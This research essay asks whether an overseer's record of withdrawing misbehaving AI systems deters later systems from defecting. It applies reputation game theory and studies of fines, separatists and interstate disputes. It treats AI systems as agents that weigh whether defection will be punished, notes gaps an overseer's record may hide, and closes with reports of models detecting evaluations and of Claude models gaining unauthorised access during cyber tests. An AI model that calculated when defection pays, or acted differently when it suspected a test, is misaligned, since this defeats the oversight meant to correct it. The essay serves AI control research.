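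This argument seems suspect because the overseer must always give up something enormous today for something larger tomorrow, and the argument fails if anyone can foresee an end to the growth. Milgrom and Roberts also describe equilibria of the endless game in which the chain fights every rival except, say, every hundredth one, and everyone expects this. Systems might similarly come to expect an overseer to punish all of them except its flagship. Sparing the flagship would then not harm the overseer's reputation with the other systems, so the overseer would have no reason to punish it.

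### From $100 million to $10 billion

The size of r depends on how many overseers would bear one cost but not another. Nobody has measured this, but we can explore it with a simple model in which each overseer has a fixed limit, the highest cost it would bear to withdraw a misbehaving system. The model leaves out strategy, so an overseer withdraws any misbehaving system whose withdrawal would cost less than its limit, without considering later systems.

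Suppose overseers' limits on what they would pay to withdraw a system start at $1 million and follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail. With an exponent of 0.5, the share of overseers willing to pay a given cost halves each time the cost rises fourfold. An overseer that has paid a cost E would therefore pay a larger cost L later with probability (E/L)^0.5. After a $100 million withdrawal, the chance of a $10 billion one is (1/100)^0.5, or 0.1, up from 0.01 before any withdrawal.

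The early withdrawal makes the threat ten times more believable, but it is still far too weak to deter a system with b = 0.5. Deterring that system requires E/L to be at least 0.5², so the earlier withdrawal must have cost at least a quarter as much as the later one, here $2.5 billion. The next table shows how this minimum changes with the exponent. A higher exponent means fewer overseers have very high limits.

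| Cost of the earlier withdrawal | Chance of a $10 billion one, exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| $100 million | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $1 billion | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| $2.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $5 billion | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

As the exponent approaches zero, every entry approaches 1. The earlier derivation assumed this limit, resolve at any price, so it is the most optimistic member of this family. At the other end, with an exponent of 1, the earlier withdrawal has to cost half as much as the later one.

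Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a past withdrawal becomes weaker evidence as the stakes rise. Suppose stakes double with each system, the exponent is 0.5, and the overseer has withdrawn a $100 million system. The $200 million system complies, and the $400 million one is on the borderline. The $800 million system defects because it puts the chance of withdrawal at only 0.35. If the overseer withdraws it, the next system complies, the one after that is on the borderline, and the third defects. If stakes grow more than fourfold from each system to the next, every system defects, even if the overseer has withdrawn all the ones before it.

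It may be better to measure losses relative to the company's size than in dollars. For a company that has grown 25-fold since its early withdrawal, a $10 billion loss might matter about as much as a $400 million loss would have mattered then. On that assumption the chance is (100/400)^0.5, or 0.5, and the old record is just good enough. Growth in the company's wealth therefore offsets growth in the stakes, unless earlier withdrawals have used up what it can afford to lose. But the new system may provide a larger share of the company's income than the old one did, in which case withdrawing it would be a larger loss even after adjusting for the company's size.

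### Why imitation weakens the evidence

The dollar example ignored that overseers may withdraw strategically, so it made early withdrawals look more informative than they are. As a reputation for resolve becomes more valuable, more ordinary overseers will make a cheap withdrawal to get one, and this pooling makes them harder to distinguish from resolute overseers.

Suppose an overseer would lose V if later systems concluded that the overseer was ordinary. The overseer then withdraws a $100 million system whenever its own limit plus V is at least $100 million. If V is zero, the chance of a later $10 billion withdrawal, given the first withdrawal, is 0.1, as in the earlier example. If V is $75 million, overseers with limits as low as $25 million also withdraw the system, and the chance falls to 0.05. If V is $99 million or more, every overseer withdraws the system, and the chance is 0.01, the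 same as before the first withdrawal.

A company that expects to sell a $10 billion system probably has a V far above $100 million. The early withdrawal is a modest investment for such a company, whether or not it intends to withdraw the later system. Later systems could work this out, so the wide gap in value that makes a reputation worth having also makes a cheap withdrawal unconvincing.

Milgrom and Roberts found that this effect reinforces itself. When a chain can use its reputation more often or sooner, more kinds of chain are willing to fight. Rivals then expect more fighting and stay away more often, which makes the reputation more valuable, so even more kinds of chain fight. In some versions of their model, if enough markets are left to protect, every chain that chooses its response for profit will fight an early rival. Rivals can then learn from the fight only that the chain is not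 the kind that mechanically gives in every time.

Even with pooling, the early withdrawal is useful because it keeps an existing reputation from collapsing. To raise its reputation, a resolved overseer would have to go further than other types would be willing to. Kreps and Wilson admitted that pooling came easily in their game because each player had only two actions, and they pointed to work by Milgrom and Roberts in which players choose from a continuous range and the types can separate. An overseer has such a range, since it can withdraw a system for a week or for good, in one market or everywhere. If V is $2 billion, an overseer with a limit of zero would spend up to $2 billion for the reputation, so a resolved overseer could set itself apart only with a withdrawal that costs more than that. Few companies have an early product whose withdrawal would cost that much.

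### Records set under pressure

Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, analyzed what happens when the temptation to give up a reputation varies randomly. One of their applications, online selling, resembles the overseer's problem. A seller receives orders of varying value. An honest seller always delivers, but an opportunistic one can take the money and send nothing. Cheating gains the seller more on a valuable order but ends its good reputation.

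Delivering a cheap order does not improve a seller's reputation, because an opportunist would deliver it too. The seller's reputation improves only when it delivers an order more valuable than any before. Opportunists cheat, if they do, on these record orders, and the premium a seller can charge depends on the most valuable order it has delivered. Applied to AI, this means that an overseer that has already made a $500 million withdrawal gains no reputation from making several $50 million ones. The systems that test the overseer most are those that would cost more to withdraw than any before.

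The main model follows the same logic, but with the effect of outside conditions reversed. Each period, an agent decides whether to continue some burdensome good behaviour or quit permanently. A strong agent always continues. A weak one is more inclined to continue when outside conditions are favourable and when its reputation is high. Gryglewicz and Kolb call these conditions "stakes", but high stakes make good behaviour easier in their model and harder in the overseer's case.

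The model has a single equilibrium, in which an agent's reputation depends only on its initial reputation and the worst conditions it has come through. In one of the paper's parameter settings, conditions average 1 and an agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. Weak and strong agents both always carry on while conditions stay above about 0.46, so observers learn nothing. If conditions drop to 0.3, only about 28% of weak agents carry on, and the reputation of an agent that does so rises to 0.78. It stays there until conditions fall below 0.3. Every weak agent quits if conditions fall below about 0.10, so any agent that still carries on must be strong.

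A reputation earned this way also changes what the agent does next. A weak agent that has survived conditions of 0.3 will certainly carry on at 0.4, where it might have quit before, because its reputation now gives it more to lose. Gryglewicz and Kolb note that this could look like the sunk cost fallacy to a naive observer. For the same reason, an ordinary overseer that had accepted a large loss to withdraw one system might readily accept another loss of the same size.

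The market does not always learn the truth about an agent. In another setting, where the cost of carrying on is slightly lower, a weak agent whose reputation has reached 0.75 will carry on through any conditions. Reputation can then never climb from a low level past 0.75, however long the agent behaves well. This ceiling exists because that setting limits how bad conditions can get, whereas the cost of withdrawing an AI system has no obvious limit.

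Gryglewicz and Kolb illustrate the main model with oil companies that fund green projects to look responsible. In 2020, when oil demand and prices were low, several Canadian producers announced cuts of nearly C$2 billion to environmental projects, and a major investment fund said the cuts vindicated its decision to sell its shares in the companies. The fund evidently could not judge how responsible the companies were from their green spending in earlier years, when they could easily afford it.

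Their results cover stakes that fluctuate, including those that tend to stay at one level for a while, but not stakes that climb steadily. If the stakes of AI systems keep climbing, each new system is likely to have higher stakes than any before it. An overseer would then face a real test of its resolve every time a system misbehaved, and could never rely for long on the reputation it earned by passing the last one.

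### When resolve itself changes

In the models so far, each overseer has a fixed character that observers try to discover. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016), a working paper on disputes between states, lets that character change. A defending state faces two disputes in turn. In each, a challenger offers it a share of something both want, and the defender accepts or goes to war. The defender is either resolute or irresolute, and only it knows which. Its character stays the same from the first dispute to the second with a probability that everyone knows, between one half and one.

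An example with made-up numbers shows why that probability matters. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 10, and war is worth 7 to a resolute defender, 2 to an irresolute one and 0 to the challenger. In the second dispute, the challenger can offer 2, which only an irresolute defender will accept, or 7, which either will accept. The low offer leaves the challenger with 8 if the defender accepts and 0 if it fights, while the high offer leaves 3 for certain. The challenger therefore makes the high offer only if it thinks the chance of facing a resolute defender is above 5/8. Even if fighting in the first dispute proved beyond doubt that the defender was resolute then, the challenger will still make the low offer unless resolve carries over with a probability above 5/8.

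This is the limit r in another setting. Even a perfect record of past resolve is evidence of present resolve only to the extent that the resolve is likely to have lasted.

In Sartori's model, however, reputations form most readily when resolve is moderately likely to last. A fight reveals something only if an irresolute defender sometimes accepts the low offer, and the challenger has to compensate it for giving up its chance of a reputation. A reputation is most useful to a defender that will also be irresolute in the next dispute, so the more persistent resolve is, the more compensation an irresolute defender demands. Beyond some point, the challenger prefers to make a generous offer that every defender accepts, from which it learns nothing.

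In the model, a resolute state also has a reason to build a reputation if it expects its resolve to weaken, because it can act now and rely on the reputation later. A state that will always be willing to fight doesn't need one. Sartori suggests that this may help to explain why China shelled islands near Taiwan in 1954, when Mao believed that events were moving against him. A developer that doubts whether its future managers would withdraw a $10 billion product has the same motive to withdraw a cheaper one today. But if later systems recognise this motive, they will also recognise that the developer doubted its future managers' resolve.

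Sartori's findings on larger future stakes are the least encouraging for the proposal. If both sides expect the next dispute to matter far more than the present one, which she treats as a discount factor above one, a reputation becomes so valuable that even irresolute defenders refuse any low offer that a resolute one would refuse, so fighting doesn't distinguish the two types. She infers that fighting in Korea was unlikely to earn the United States a reputation for resolve, to the extent that American leaders anticipated crises in Europe. But if the larger dispute comes as a surprise, a reputation formed earlier still matters, as long as resolve is likely enough to carry over between disputes of such different size.

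AI developers that invest in ever larger systems presumably expect them to be worth more, which puts overseers in the unfavourable case. Growing stakes make it harder to build deterrence when challengers start out sceptical, but they are compatible with keeping up deterrence that already exists. That is why the chain-store derivation above seemed to show that growth does no harm. In the chain-store game, early systems comply because they expect even an ordinary overseer to punish them, so nobody has to learn anything. Sartori looks at challengers that will risk a challenge unless they learn something new from the first dispute.

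In her model, reputations form more easily when the same two states will meet again, because a challenger is more willing to risk a low offer if it can use what it learns. This doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because a withdrawn system won't be there to use what it learned. Unless systems care about their successors, they have less reason to test their overseer, and the overseer will have fewer chances to show what it would do.

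*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of conflicts, found that a reputation for resolve had effects beyond the immediate circumstances of the dispute in which it was formed. But even a reputation that carries over between disputes may not lead to steady conduct. In a model by Baser (2024), in *Reputations and Change in International Relations*, observers know that a state's resolve may have changed without their noticing, so they give states with poor reputations the benefit of the doubt. Because a damaged reputation can recover, the states with the best reputations are the most tempted to back down and let their reputations suffer. By that logic, an overseer that has just been admired for withdrawing an AI system could be the one most likely to let the next defection pass.

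### Five tests of an informative withdrawal

A withdrawal can deter later systems only if a resolved overseer was more likely to make it than an ordinary one, and if those systems connect it with misconduct. These two conditions suggest five tests.

1. The overseer chose it freely. In the introductory example, where a quarter of ordinary overseers withdrew a misbehaving system, one withdrawal raised the reputation from 0.2 to 0.5. Now add an 80% chance that a court would have ordered the withdrawal anyway. Ordinary overseers then withdraw 85% of the time, and the reputation rises only to about 0.23. An overseer that acts well before any order is likely, or goes further than an order requires, gives better evidence.

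2. The overseer paid for it. What counts is the loss that the overseer itself bears, after insurance, compensation from suppliers and sales of any replacement. If others cover 90% of a $100 million loss, the overseer has shown only that it would bear $10 million, and in the Pareto example the chance of a $10 billion withdrawal drops from 0.1 to 0.03. A rollback, or a withdrawal made just before a better model goes on sale, costs little and so proves little.

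3. The system's misconduct caused it. Systems compare what happens to those that defect with what happens to those that comply. If an overseer withdraws 60% of defecting systems and 50% of compliant ones, perhaps because it is always cutting costs, defection raises the risk by only 10 percentage points. It is that difference which has to reach the threshold b. A system with b = 0.4 would defect, even though the overseer withdraws systems all the time.

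4. The overseer kept it up until it had dealt with the fault. A product that earns $5 million a day has to stay off the market for 20 days to cost $100 million in sales. If customers complain and the company restores it unchanged after two days, the company has paid a tenth of that. Worse, it has revealed a price at which it gives in, which later systems can use as an upper limit on its resolve. Bringing a system back early because engineers have really fixed it does not have this effect, provided that outsiders can tell the difference.

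5. Later systems can see it. They need to learn that the withdrawal happened, what it cost and why the overseer made it, and they also need to learn of the cases in which the overseer did nothing. A history that the overseer can edit is worth much less, since, as *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) shows for firms, the power to erase past actions slows the building of a reputation. An ordinary overseer could publicise its one withdrawal and delete the ten defections it tolerated.

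## Does a record of punishment deter people, firms and states?

Game theorists assume that challengers study a punisher's record and draw sensible conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this assumption on students playing for money, on paper mills and on governments. Past punishment clearly affected the students' later behaviour and probably affected the mills', but scholars still disagree about whether it affects governments. Few of these studies compare small cases with much larger ones, the comparison that matters most for AI.

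### Students in an entry game

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton students play a version of the chain-store game in which a defender met either four or eight entrants in turn. Each defender had a one-in-three chance of being "committed", with payoffs that made fighting the best choice. Entrants knew these odds and could see how the defender had treated earlier entrants, but did not know the defender's type. An uncommitted defender scored 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 for letting an entrant in and 70 for fighting one. Students played the whole sequence four times and earned between $18 and $30.

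An uncommitted defender therefore gave up 90 points by fighting and gained 140 for each entrant it deterred. In the notation of the chain-store game, a is 140/90, or about 1.56. An entrant indifferent between entering and staying out should stay out with probability 1/a, or 64%, and enter with probability 36%.

| | Theory, four entrants | Theory, eight entrants | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
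| First entrant challenges | 36% of the time | Never | Over 80% of the time with four entrants, and about as often with eight |
| Uncommitted defender fights the first entrant | Sometimes | Always | Less than half the time in both games |
| Entrants challenge a defender who has backed down before | Always | Always | Usually |

The number of entrants made much less difference than theory predicts. Defenders with eight entrants to deter had more reason to fight the first one than defenders with four, but were 24 percentage points less likely to do so.

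Reputations still formed, but later than they should have. Defenders fought more against the second and third entrants, and from the third round on, entrants tended to stay away from defenders who had never backed down. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones. They evidently didn't value fighting for its own sake, because when Tingley and Walter ran a version with a single entrant, uncommitted defenders fought only 8% of the time.

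Practice helped the defenders a little. They fought early entrants more often as they repeated the game, but even in the last repetition, those facing eight entrants gave in to the first about half the time. Entrants hardly changed their behaviour. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterwards that 160 points were better than 70, which is true in any single round but ignores the effect on later ones. Others made the opposite mistake and kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, when there was little left to protect. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had found a milder version of this second mistake in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and eight entrants, where half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet backed down still fought in the second-to-last round.

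Two motives may explain why so many students challenged in the first round. Some entrants complained that the game favoured defenders, and may have entered to make it fairer. Others may have expected many defenders to give in, as many did. Dislike of risk can't be the reason, because Camerer and Weigelt, who tested a similar model in 1988, pointed out that it should make entrants enter less often than the theory predicts.

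The students' mistakes made early fights more informative than they would be in theory. If every uncommitted defender fights the first entrant, as they should in theory with eight entrants, the probability that a defender who fights is committed stays at 1/3. If only half of them fight, as in the last repetition, a fight raises that probability to 1/2. Early challenges also let defenders build a record, whereas in the chain-store model a strong threat deters early entrants, so there is no record.

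This modestly supports the proposal to withdraw early AI systems. If some companies wouldn't see the long-term value of withdrawing a system, a company that does withdraw one stands out. But companies have more time and better advice than students in an hour-long session, so they may copy a resolved overseer more reliably. The experiment also used the same payoffs in every round, so it didn't test whether fighting over 90 points would impress an entrant if the next fight meant losing 9,000.

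### Fines for paper mills

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) measured whether firms notice when a regulator punishes another firm, using data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their own discharges of two common water pollutants every month. State agencies and regional offices of the Environmental Protection Agency enforced limits on these discharges, and over the nine years they imposed just 24 fines for exceeding them. The fines averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000.

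In the year after an additional fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the state. The estimates for individual cases ran from 31% to 75%. When the analysis allowed for an extra effect on the fined mill, the average reduction rose only to 67%, so the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect dropped to about 27% in the second year, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect.

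Shimshack and Ward found that unexplained runs of violations died out within about three months, while a fine came more than five months after the violation on average. The improvement after a fine is therefore unlikely to be just a bad spell ending on its own. Mills also don't appear to have responded to fines by hiding their pollution. If they had, they should have reported more violations when an inspector was present, but their compliance after a fine was about the same whether or not one was there.

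Larger fines had larger effects, but the relationship was fairly weak. A 1% larger fine was associated with a 0.11% lower violation rate. At that rate, a fine ten times as large would lower violations by only about a fifth. Non-monetary punishments, such as formal notices and administrative orders, had no detectable effect, though there were only 44 of them, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result should worry an overseer that hopes to build a reputation through warnings and other mild measures.

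The study supports the idea that a regulator can influence many AI developers by penalising one of them. The mills were in the same industry, under the same authority and the same kind of rule, so each could easily imagine being fined next. The study offers less support for the idea that a developer can influence its later AI systems by withdrawing an earlier one. Collecting a $48,000 fine takes a regulator little more than staff time, and nobody doubted that the agencies could do it again. The mills had to judge whether their regulator would bother to punish them, whereas a valuable AI system has to judge whether its overseer would accept a huge loss to withdraw it.

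The rapid fading also suggests that a punishment has to be recent to deter. Shimshack and Ward reasoned that mills give more weight to recent events because they think the regulator's policy may have changed. AI systems could have the same doubt about a company whose managers and finances change quickly.

### Governments and separatists

A government that fights a separatist movement suffers heavy losses, which makes it a closer match for an overseer withdrawing a profitable system. Other groups may also be watching. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to make concessions to one group if their country had many ethnic groups, or if the land that might later be disputed was very valuable. Governments that refused one group were also less likely to face a second or third challenge. Walter's later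 book, *Reputation and Civil War*, argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would bring them heavy losses.

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, disputed the first of these findings. Walter's main model covered 86 movements, while they counted about 450 in the same period. They also disagreed with her about individual cases. Among 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59%, but they put the share at 4%, or 16% on a stricter definition. For example, she recorded none for the Nagas and the Tripuris in India, although both groups had received their own states by 1972.

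When Sambanis and colleagues put their own records of concessions into Walter's model, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a statistically significant effect. Leaving India out of Walter's original analysis also halved the estimated effect and made it statistically insignificant. They also found no support for the theory in a sample from their own larger dataset.

They tested whether governments refuse concessions to protect a reputation, but did not directly test whether refusing deters later challenges. Testing for deterrence also requires accurate records of who received concessions, so the coding errors weaken confidence in Walter's finding that refusal does deter later challenges.

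Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain why studies of this subject have conflicting results. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013 and separated concessions made after fighting from those made in peacetime. When a government granted one group autonomy after a war, other groups became more likely to start a war over territory, but only if they had neither autonomy nor a share of power. Their risk rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten. Peacetime concessions had no detectable effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to show firmly that the two kinds of concession differ.

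Their explanation is that groups copy the methods that have worked for others. They cite a rebel leader from India's Bodo minority who in 1989 justified violence by pointing out that the government had negotiated only with groups that showed their force. By this logic, an overseer could give its AI systems more freedom without encouraging defection, provided it didn't do so in response to defection, for example by relaxing a rule because a system had just broken it.

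### Past conduct or present interests?

The longest argument about reputation concerns disputes between states. During the Cold War, American leaders often justified fighting in unimportant places on the grounds that backing down there would invite challenges elsewhere. From the 1990s, several scholars went through the historical record looking for evidence that adversaries really reasoned this way, and found little. *Revisiting Reputation*, the 2015 study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, describes three of them:

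- Ted Hopf (1994) found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.
- Jonathan Mercer (1996) argued that leaders put an adversary's retreat down to the circumstances of that crisis, so a retreat does not create a reputation for weakness.
- Daryl Press (2005) studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War. He found no evidence that they judged opponents by whether they had backed down before. Power and interests in the crisis at hand explained their judgments far better.

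Mercer's theory supports the proposal more than it first appears to. He thought that people attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to its situation. A state can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries by standing firm, without earning one for irresolution when it gives way. If AI systems judged overseers in the same way, they would treat a withdrawal as evidence of the overseers' character, and an act of tolerance would do little damage to the overseers' reputation. This is nearly the reverse of the chain-store game, where one act of tolerance ruins a reputation. Mercer also warned that observers who badly want to see a state as irresolute may do so even after it has won a war.

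Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the sceptics' claim statistically, using 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. They looked at whether a country that had yielded in a dispute without using force was more likely to face new challenges over the following decade. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to be the target of a new dispute as one that had not yielded for ten years. This comparison controls for military strength, alliances, distance and how often each country got into disputes. They also found an effect when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time.

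Standing firm also helped deter challenges, though the evidence is less clear. Countries that had not fought and won in the past ten years were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won the year before. That result disappeared when the analysis left out how active each country was in international disputes.

Several of their other results bear on AI:

- *Bystanders learned less than participants.* When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the country that had won the earlier concession, the increase in risk dropped from over 100% to about 60%. Later AI systems would all be bystanders. The paper mills were more encouraging on this point, because bystanders there responded almost as strongly as the mill that paid.
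- *The issue mattered a great deal.* Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant. A company that withdraws a system for deceiving users may therefore teach later systems little about how it would respond to hacking.
- *Reputations outlived leaders.* A country's risk was about the same whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in power. So a change of management at an AI company might matter less to observers than Patell and Guest's type shift problem suggests, at least if AI systems also judge the institution more than the people.

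Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that Press found no trace of these effects of reputation because he looked for them in the records of crises. Observers use a state's past conduct to estimate how much it cares about something, and they have already made that estimate by the time a crisis begins. Leaders then talk about their opponent's interests without mentioning where their estimate came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's behaviour over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for a colony. Once the crisis had started, Argentine representatives said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough, so the records of the crisis alone don't show that reputation played a part.

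The two camps have since moved closer together. In an exchange in War on the Rocks, one critic accepted that a state's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but still rejected the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2021 review article, describes the newer books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and as clarifying when it matters most. Even Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that reputation had a smaller effect than many traditional measures of power and circumstance.

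### From small cases to large ones

Most of the positive evidence comes from repeated cases of similar size. The students played for the same points in every round. The fines varied, but they were for the same offence in the same industry, and most were small for a large mill. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo sorted disputes by issue and participant, but did not test whether conduct in a minor dispute predicts what happens in a major one.

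Hopf's study comes closest to that test, and its findings went against the Cold War theory. The United States accepted losses in peripheral conflicts partly to convince the Soviet Union that it would defend Europe, but Soviet leaders apparently did not draw that conclusion from those conflicts. They may have thought that Europe mattered so much to the United States that its conduct elsewhere was irrelevant. In that case, ignoring the record made deterrence stronger, because America's interest in Europe gave it a reason to fight. An AI system that considered only present interests would have less reason to expect withdrawal, because its commercial value gives its overseer a reason not to withdraw it.

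Walter's finding about valuable land also involves unequal stakes. It suggests that governments resist a minor challenge more firmly when they have more to lose later, as they would if they cared about reputation. But governments with little resolve have the same incentive, so pooling is a problem here too. *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov and Giritligil, 2021) describes a similar incentive in a repeated game with varying stakes. An employer hires an agent whose aims probably differ from its own, and the agent has reason to behave well in the early rounds to protect its reputation.

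People sometimes draw conclusions from acts of a completely different kind. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, recounts that Soviet officials were impressed when Ronald Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers, according to an aide to the Speaker of the House, who had met them in Moscow. Goldfien and colleagues argue that a leader's choices at home may shape their international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. If they are right, an AI company's other costly decisions, such as turning down a lucrative contract on principle, could also contribute to its reputation for resolve. But one second-hand story is weak evidence that a labour dispute changed anyone's expectations about war.

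An AI system that is too valuable to lose may be able to use published revenue figures to estimate what its withdrawal would cost, but it can't see how resolved its overseer is.

A system that reasoned like the leaders Press describes would judge its risk of withdrawal by its own revenue and ignore the overseer's record. One that reasoned as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect would use the record to estimate the overseer's resolve. If the overseer had only ever withdrawn products worth $100 million, a system worth $10 billion would probably feel safe either way. A system worth $150 million would reach different conclusions depending on how it reasoned, because only the second approach takes into account that the overseer recently accepted a loss nearly as large.

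A failure to punish should be better evidence of how an overseer will act in larger cases than a punishment is. An overseer that won't give up a $100 million product over a serious violation is unlikely to give up a $10 billion one over the same violation. But this reasoning can go wrong. Argentina's foreign minister reasoned that Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects in Rhodesia, so it was unlikely to fight for the Falkland Islands, which had fewer than 2,000 people. Britain sent a task force and retook the islands, perhaps because an invasion by a foreign army was a different kind of challenge from the ones it had let pass.

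## Would later AI systems know the record, believe it and care?

Argentina's foreign minister misjudged Britain, but he knew what Britain had done over Suez and Rhodesia, believed it had happened and thought it mattered to his plans. An AI system might not know about an earlier withdrawal, might doubt that it happened or might think it irrelevant to its plans. In any of these cases, the withdrawal would not deter the system, however large a sacrifice it had been.

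### What a model can find out

A language model can learn about a withdrawal from its training data, a web search or its instructions. Developers select the training data, write many of the instructions and decide which models may search. This gives them more control over what models learn than a chain store has over what its rivals read. Training data stop at a certain date, so a model that can't search may know nothing about a withdrawal that happened shortly before its release.

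A good reputation may still be possible when others know only the recent past. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, modelled a seller whose buyers see only how often it made an effort in its last few sales, not the order. The buyers think the seller might be a kind that always makes an effort. Pei proved that a patient seller can then earn nearly the full value of a good reputation, even if each buyer sees only the latest sale.

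The proof shows that it never pays the seller to exploit a clean record and rebuild it later. In this model, effort costs less when buyers trust the seller, so if winning back wary buyers were worthwhile, keeping their trust in the first place would have been even more so. A profit-seeking seller therefore spoils a clean record at most once, and buyers who see a clean record can rely on it.

The condition about costs carries over to AI fairly well, since the overseer loses nothing by having a policy of withdrawing defectors while systems comply. The condition about evidence does not carry over, because an overseer has nothing to show when systems comply, whereas Pei's seller shows what it is like in every sale. If a model knew the history of only its three predecessors and all three had complied, it would not know about the last withdrawal and would have only its prior to go on. To prevent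 this, the record would have to go back to the last defection, however long ago that was.

Longer memories also have a drawback, because they make an occasional lapse less damaging to a reputation. Suppose buyers see the last ten sales and the seller shirks in one sale out of ten. Buyers who notice the lapse know the seller isn't perfectly reliable, but they put the chance of a lapse this time at only about 10%, so most would still buy. Similarly, a system with a deterrence threshold of 0.5 that saw nine withdrawals and one act of tolerance would expect withdrawal with a probability of about 0.9 and comply. The overseer could therefore spare one system in ten and still deter such systems.

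### A record with gaps

An overseer may also delete parts of its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, also by Pei, compares two kinds of firm. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never deletes anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality for each sale and can erase any sale from its record, which costs less than supplying high quality. Customers see only the remaining record and can't tell how many sales were erased.

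An opportunistic firm still has some reason to behave well, because a long enough good record convinces everyone. But customers expect an honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust firms with short ones. Pei proved that if firms tend to stay in business for long enough, this early distrust eliminates practically all the gains from a reputation, even when only a small share of firms are opportunistic.

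The proposal to withdraw early AI systems has the same weakness, because later systems can't tell how many tolerated defections are missing from an overseer's record. A promise to keep complete records wouldn't fix this, since Pei found that even slight doubt about such a promise seriously reduces its value.

Customers notice when a product is withdrawn, but tolerated defections are much easier to hide, and sometimes the overseer doesn't know about them either. In July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident was found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts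 and found no others as serious. An outside register would help later systems to trust the record, but it could list only incidents that somebody had found.

Later systems may also learn more from how their predecessors behaved than from what the overseer did. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studied buyers who see all earlier buyers' choices but only a few of the seller's actions. Trust can build so slowly under these conditions that a patient seller gains nothing from good conduct, and showing each buyer a few more past actions doesn't solve the problem. The solution in buyer-seller games is a sign of the seller's present conduct that could not exist if the seller were shirking, such as an unforgeable quality certificate on some of its products. Warnings about bad products are not enough on their own.

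Models are trained on a great deal of their predecessors' output, most of it compliant, but on much less text about what would have happened if those predecessors had not complied. It is hard to think of anything that would fully prove an overseer's intentions. A legal duty to withdraw that a court would enforce is probably better evidence than a longer list of past cases, because it concerns what the overseer would have to do now.

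### Could the threat be a test?

A system that knows about a withdrawal may still doubt that it happened. In the introductory example, one withdrawal raised an overseer's reputation from 0.2 to 0.5, and the system's threshold for complying was 0.4. Suppose the system suspects that somebody invented the report to test it, and would leave the reputation at 0.2 if the report were false. It then complies only if it thinks the report is at least two-thirds likely to be true. Even a system that believes the whole record might think the threat it now faces is a test.

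Current models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, describes what the UK's AI Security Institute found when it tested frontier models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The share of episodes in which it decided that it was, or changed what it did, could be far lower. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

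Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos 5.2. The models were asked to classify the transcripts, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

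Anthropic has tried to measure whether the suspicion changes a model's behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

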